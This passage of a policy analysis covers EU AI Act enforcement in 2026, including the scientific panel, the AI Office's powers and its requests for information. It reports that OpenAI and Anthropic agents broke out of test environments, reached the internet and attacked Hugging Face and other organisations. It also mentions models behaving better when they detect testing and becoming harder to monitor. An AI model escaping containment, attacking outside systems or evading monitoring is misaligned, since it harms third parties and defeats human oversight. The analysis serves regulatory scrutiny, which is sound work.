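The panel cannot fine a company, inspect its computers, stop a release or make the AI Office investigate. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, part of the preamble, goes further and describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital cannot oblige the Commission to act.

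If the Office refuses a request for a company's documents, it must give the panel its reasons, and it must report regularly to the AI Board on such requests. The regulation does not require it to do either when it closes an alert. More than half of the panel could therefore warn about a model, and the Office could close the alert without telling the Board or the public.

The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing alerts with the names of models and companies removed, along with a summary of the Office's decision. The final regulation requires neither. It does require the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential business information and anything touching on the EU's strategic interests.

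Secrecy is sensible while an alert is open, because publishing it could show attackers which model to use or damage a company over a suspicion. These reasons weaken once the Office has closed the case. A panel member could resign in protest, but the duty of confidentiality would limit what they could say.

### The panel's work up to December 2026

The panel's first urgent subject was the behaviour of AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen about such losses of control. The members also discussed self-improving AI systems and whether models are becoming harder to monitor.

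Virkkunen said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She may be right, but she reached that view without waiting for the panel to publish an opinion.

The panel's clearest practical contribution so far came after the meeting, when members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

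The members first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after their appointment. They were still deciding what their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control would cover. The AI Office presented its priorities and invited them to suggest topics.

As of early December, the panel does not appear to have published an opinion or recommendation, and there is no public sign of a qualified alert. The panel could have issued an alert that remains secret, but this seems unlikely because the Commission's account of the November meeting mentions only the panel's questions to the companies.

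Yoshua Bengio, a member of the EU panel, also co-chairs the United Nations' own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On 21 September, the UN panel released a brief on the Hugging Face incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The UN panel can inform governments and the public, but no regulator backs it. The EU panel has published nothing comparable, though it has helped to question the companies directly.

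### Who the members are

The European Commission's list, which it updated on 5 November 2026, includes nationals of all 27 EU countries. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. Iceland and Norway have one each, which brings the total from the EU and EEA to 49, just above the minimum. The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

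Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish but works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel also includes two of his colleagues at the centre and two of its former members. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a German research institute, announced the selection of three more members, who are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. The quotas spread the seats across Europe, but five members still have ties to one British research centre.

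Most members are academics, but several have worked at AI companies or for organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at DeepMind. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which test models for dangerous behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can act on their own.

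People who have worked inside an AI laboratory have a better idea of which records exist and which questions the company would prefer to avoid, and this knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. They may also have friends there or sympathise with its way of thinking, which is why the published declarations of interest matter.

Panel members who work for organisations that test models may face a conflict of interest, because these organisations often need developers to give them early access. A member might hesitate to start an alert against a company whose cooperation their colleagues need. There is no evidence that this has happened. The independence rule covers members' own jobs and contracts, but does not expressly bar someone whose employer works with a developer. However, the declaration form asks about support for a member's research organisation, and the secretariat can keep a member with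 a conflict off a particular task.

Industry might complain of the opposite bias. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the organisations that urged EU leaders in November 2026 to enforce the rules on advanced models in full, according to Uuk. Four of the Code's 13 chairs also sit on the panel: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know better than almost anyone what the Code's wording was meant to achieve, but they may be inclined to defend it. On balance, the panel's members seem more likely to push the AI Office towards strictness than leniency.

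### The Advisory Forum and the lead scientific adviser

The panel is easy to confuse with two other sources of advice, the Advisory Forum and the lead scientific adviser. The Commission appointed the Forum, which has 174 members, on the same day, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The lead scientific adviser is a single person inside the AI Office.

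| | Scientific panel | Advisory Forum | Lead scientific adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 60 independent experts | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia | One scientist on the Office's staff |
| Advises | The AI Office and national authorities | The Commission and the AI Board | The AI Office |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI | The whole AI Act | General-purpose AI, especially testing |
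| Company representatives | No | Yes | No |
| Can send a qualified alert | Yes | No | No |

The Forum's members may openly speak for a company or a cause. EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles in it, as do the bodies that write technical standards. It first met on 19 June 2026. In November it adopted its rules of procedure and heard from the panel's chair and vice-chair, as the European Commission reports. Ó hÉigeartaigh also presented the panel's work to the AI Board that week, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Forum cannot start an alert itself and would have to persuade panel members to do so.

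The lead scientific adviser has more regular influence than either. The job advertisement, which Euronews quoted in May 2025, put the adviser in charge of the scientific approach to general-purpose AI in all the Office's work. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the adviser would also shape whom the Office hired, and that the Commission should look beyond its own staff. Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) that the post was still empty in December 2025. The Office had only just found a head for its AI safety unit, a job that had been vacant since the Office was set up in 2024.

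The Commission eventually chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, a professor who studies how to verify the behaviour of complex systems (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). He was still on the panel's membership list in November 2026. If the list is up to date, he advises the Office both as a member of its staff and as an independent expert. The panel's independence rule concerns ties to AI companies, so it does not clearly forbid this. But the Act also requires panel members to take instructions from nobody, which is difficult for someone who also works for the AI Office.

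### Can part-time advisers keep up with developers?

Developers have an advantage over the AI Office partly because they have more expertise and partly because they keep some information secret. The panel can help the Office a good deal with expertise. Its members know, for example, how a test can miss a dangerous ability, or how a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. They can tell the Office which questions to ask developers and whether the answers make sense.

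The panel can do much less about information that companies keep secret. If a company has not disclosed its test results, panel members cannot work them out from general expertise. They have no automatic right to read the Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office. Even when the Commission obtains documents at the panel's request, normally only three members can see them.

The panel's members also have limited time for its work. If each of the 60 experts gave it one day a week, which would be generous for people with other jobs, their work would equal that of 12 full-time staff, compared with the 36 people Stan counted in the Office's evaluation unit in July 2026.

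Britain's AI Security Institute, which has a permanent team, published tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within six days, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access, while the EU has legal powers but fewer people to use them. The newsletter describes one analyst's proposal to combine British-style expertise with those powers and to strengthen the scientific panel.

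The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. Contractors can work on a problem full-time and may be more useful than the panel for detailed testing. But the Commission decides what they work on, whereas the panel can raise a danger that the Commission has overlooked or would rather ignore.

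That independence is the best reason to have a panel, but the current rules do little to support it. Members are not paid for preparing alerts that the AI Office has not requested, and the Office can close those alerts without a public explanation. The Commission could change both rules by amending its own regulation, without reopening the AI Act. It could pay members to prepare an alert once, say, ten of them support the work, and it could publish a summary of each alert after closing it.

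## Enforcement since August 2026

The scientific panel can warn about a model, but only the Commission can make a company answer questions, change a model or take it off the market. The Commission gained those powers on 2 August 2026. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine anyone for breaking the Code itself. Its powers affect the Code indirectly, through the questions the AI Office asks and the answers it accepts.

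### What the Commission can demand

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act as the main provisions. Article 94 belongs with them because it protects the companies.

| Article | What it provides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
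| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | It must consult the AI Board first, and either lack sufficient information or be investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission can request compliance measures or safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
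| 94 | Companies have the procedural rights of EU product law, such as a chance to respond before a decision | The Commission can shorten the procedure in urgent cases |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission normally has to take these steps in order. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is a harsher measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since any such measure has to be necessary and appropriate.

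Article 93 also allows a settlement. If a company offers safeguards during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. The company cannot then withdraw its commitment, although signatories can leave the Code at any time.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Legaltech News' *EU AI Act's Next Phase Puts Pressure on Big Tech* (2026) notes. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which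 can cancel, reduce or increase it.

A company can also incur a fine for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure. The maximum fine is the same in each case, so a company cannot limit its exposure by concealing a breach to get a smaller fine.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline matters little for the most advanced models, because the leading developers have released newer ones since August 2025.

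### Dialogue first

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a post on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, reports that the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. The Office expected the dialogues to continue after 2 August and perhaps intensify.

Dialogue suits an office that has few staff and regulates a fast-changing subject. A company can explain an unusual test more easily in an hour's call than in a formal letter, and it may be franker if it does not expect a fine. But the public can't see what the Office asked or what it accepted. The fine for misleading answers applies only to formal requests under Article 91, so a company risks less by misleading the Office in an informal conversation.

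### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it requested information from AI developers. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives 29 August, in one place as the date the Commission sent the requests and in another as the date Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed them. The Commission must have sent them before 29 August, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its powers that week.

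The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, and asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
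- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Article 55 explicitly covers the first of these by requiring adequate security. It does not mention outside evaluators, which only the Code requires. The Commission can still ask about them, because Article 91 covers any information it needs to assess compliance. The Code has thus helped shape the questions that companies are legally required to answer. Outside evaluation is still not compulsory, but a company that does without it now has to explain why to the Commission, which can fine it.

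The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers gave only cursory information about their data, or none.

Virkkunen did not name any recipients. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is plausible but unconfirmed. None of the three immediately replied when Euractiv asked, and neither did Meta or Mistral AI. At least nine of the more than 30 companies that received copyright requests must have been non-signatories, because the Commission's public list of the Code's signatories had only 22 names at the time, including xAI.

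There is no sign that the Commission used different questions for signatories and for companies that had refused to sign. According to Mätzler, the questions varied with providers' obligations, so providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. By that account, companies avoided a formal request by talking to the Office beforehand, whether or not they had signed, though signing probably makes such talks easier.

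The letters were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses similar language for a first letter, which the Commission can follow with a formal decision if the company does not answer. Euractiv describes a similar procedure here, in which the Commission can send another request if a company ignores the first, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply.

### The Hugging Face incident

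The first serious test of the rules had come a few weeks earlier. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident" in July 2026. Two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

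According to 高, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post" and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 31 July, two days before those powers took effect, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). This advice was sensible but did not address Benifei's point about how the EU finds out when the monitoring fails.

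OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office under the AI Act and also disclosed it to the public. This does not contradict Benifei, since a company can publish a post before it files a report or at about the same time. The Code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, so the Office could have heard the news from the press without OpenAI missing any deadline.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may fall outside the rules. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in at a technology company does not clearly fit any of these categories. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act does not clearly do, so a developer that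 has not signed the Code could more easily argue that it has nothing to report.

### The incidents that OpenAI did not report

Two later disclosures showed how much depends on the company's own judgement. In September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation.

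A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum for themselves. Euractiv concludes that the company may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

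A narrow reading of "serious" may be right. If every odd action by an agent counted, the Office would receive more reports than it could read, and the important ones would be harder to find. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, it may have had no duty to report anything. But the company itself investigated the facts, judged how serious they were and decided whether to tell the regulator, and outsiders had to bring the matter to light.

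The Commission warned developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. It could also publish examples of what they have to report, including cases where a model escapes its test environment but causes little or no damage, because a later escape could be more harmful.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or prototyping. Huxiu points out that the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" reinforce this exclusion, because a company becomes a provider by offering a model in the EU. On this reading, a developer could keep a dangerous model in its laboratory for months without having to give the AI Office a risk assessment.

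The opposing argument is that lawmakers intended at least some duties to begin before release, because the Act's duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the threshold for systemic risk can arise during training. The Code also has signatories assess risks during development, though a voluntary text cannot extend the Act's reach.

Stan identifies one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face as Sol, OpenAI's flagship, while Huxiu treats the models as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the exemption is a much weaker defence than it would be for an unreleased model, though OpenAI could still argue that the test itself was research.

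*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. The Commission's interpretation would serve the purpose of the rules better, since a model that attacks outside organisations can harm them whether or not anyone can buy it. However, it is harder to reconcile with the wording of the definition, and a court may have to decide.

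Timing gives the companies another defence. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine. It would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after 2 August, for example that a company still had inadequate security or had given a misleading answer to a formal request.

Some American states have tried to close the same gap. Huxiu notes that development, not just release, triggers Illinois's AI safety law, although the main disclosure duties still apply at deployment.

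### From requests towards investigations

In October the Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The scientific panel had contributed to the questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to ensure that companies follow the rules.

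A request for information does not open proceedings, and the Commission was still making that distinction in December. Some coverage nevertheless made the matter sound like a formal case. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" the two companies, which was true only in the ordinary sense of the word.

The Commission asked for more details in November. According to Uuk, it wanted to know about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about monitoring concerns future models as well as the summer's events. If developers can no longer tell what their models are doing, they may not notice an incident in time to report it.

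On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign of a formal proceeding, a compulsory model evaluation or a fine under the rules for general-purpose AI.

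In four months, the Commission has publicly used only the first of its powers, though that is not long for a new regulator, and a hasty case that failed in court would do lasting damage. November's open letter to EU leaders called for the Commission to go through the full sequence, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German MEP and ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

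### Staff, contractors and outside reports

The AI Office needs specialists to check companies' answers. In September the New York Times reported that the Office's AI safety unit had about 40 people. This is probably the unit that had 36 in late July, so it seems to have grown slightly, but it is still far short of the 100 the Code's chairs wanted. According to Uuk, the newspaper found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

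If a company reports that its model failed a test of a dangerous capability 98 times out of 100, the Office would need access to the right version of the model, people who can run the test and enough computing power to repeat it in order to check the result. Outside contractors such as METR can do some of the work, but someone at the Office still has to choose the test, supervise the contractor and decide what the result means.

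The Office can also learn from people who know something that a company has not reported. European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
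| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible breaches of the Act |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Alleged breaches by the provider of that model |

The Office promises to keep the information confidential. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of the three for safety, because employees can see test results and internal warnings long before outsiders can. A company that builds on a model is better placed to notice missing documentation or a sudden change in the model's behaviour.

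The public tool covers AI systems, such as chatbots, while the downstream channel covers models but is open only to companies that build on them. Neither is well suited to an author who suspects that a developer ignored copyright rules in training, or to an organisation that a model attacks during a test, unless the organisation also builds products on that model. The author and the organisation can still write to the AI Office, but they have no dedicated route for complaints about models.

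Tips also create work for an office of this size, which has to sort serious reports from weak ones. It has not yet published figures on how many tips it has received or acted on, so it is hard to tell whether the channels have reduced its dependence on what companies choose to report.

### A wider remit

The 2024 Act let the AI Office oversee an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the underlying model. While the Office was preparing to enforce the rules for models, the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, strengthened its oversight role and extended it to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

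When one company makes both an AI system and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. If a small software company builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model.

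This division prevents 27 authorities from examining the same product from the same American company. Many countries were also behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact points for supervision, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

The change also makes the Commission less dependent on the Code, because it can now influence the large developers through their products, whether or not they have signed. For example, it can act directly against a developer's chatbot if the chatbot manipulates users in a prohibited way or fails to tell them that they are talking to a machine. The Code does not cover these product duties.

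The AI Office now has to deal with banned practices and transparency rules as well as systemic risk. If its staff does not grow to match, everyday complaints about chatbots could draw people away from the slower work of examining models.

The Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the Digital Services Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers that law the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and children. The Digital Services Act does not regulate how OpenAI trains the underlying model, so the AI Act is still necessary. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments, because otherwise one team could treat a fault as a product problem while the other treats the same fault as a model problem.

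### Pressure from Washington

The US government opposes much of this. While the chairs were still writing the Code, it urged the Commission to pause the AI Act. President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". In autumn 2026, Virkkunen acknowledged that the US resisted international regulation because it feared the effect on innovation. She said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking a global agreement.

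Economic and political worries have probably made the Commission more cautious about new rules. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, since doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. It also reported that concern about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, in some cases until August 2028.

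They did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models, where the leading American companies have the most at stake. The Commission gained its powers on the original date and sent its first requests three weeks later. Both companies it has publicly confirmed questioning about safety incidents are American. If the threat of tariffs had been decisive, the general-purpose rules would have been an obvious choice to delay.

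US pressure could still influence less visible decisions, such as whether to turn a request into an investigation or how large a fine to propose, but no public evidence yet links it to one. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November has encouraged Brussels to renew its push for global rules. But Trump remains president, and Congress does not control how his administration responds to a European fine. If the decision on OpenAI and Anthropic is delayed until January, the doubts about the research exemption would explain the delay at least as well as fear of Washington.
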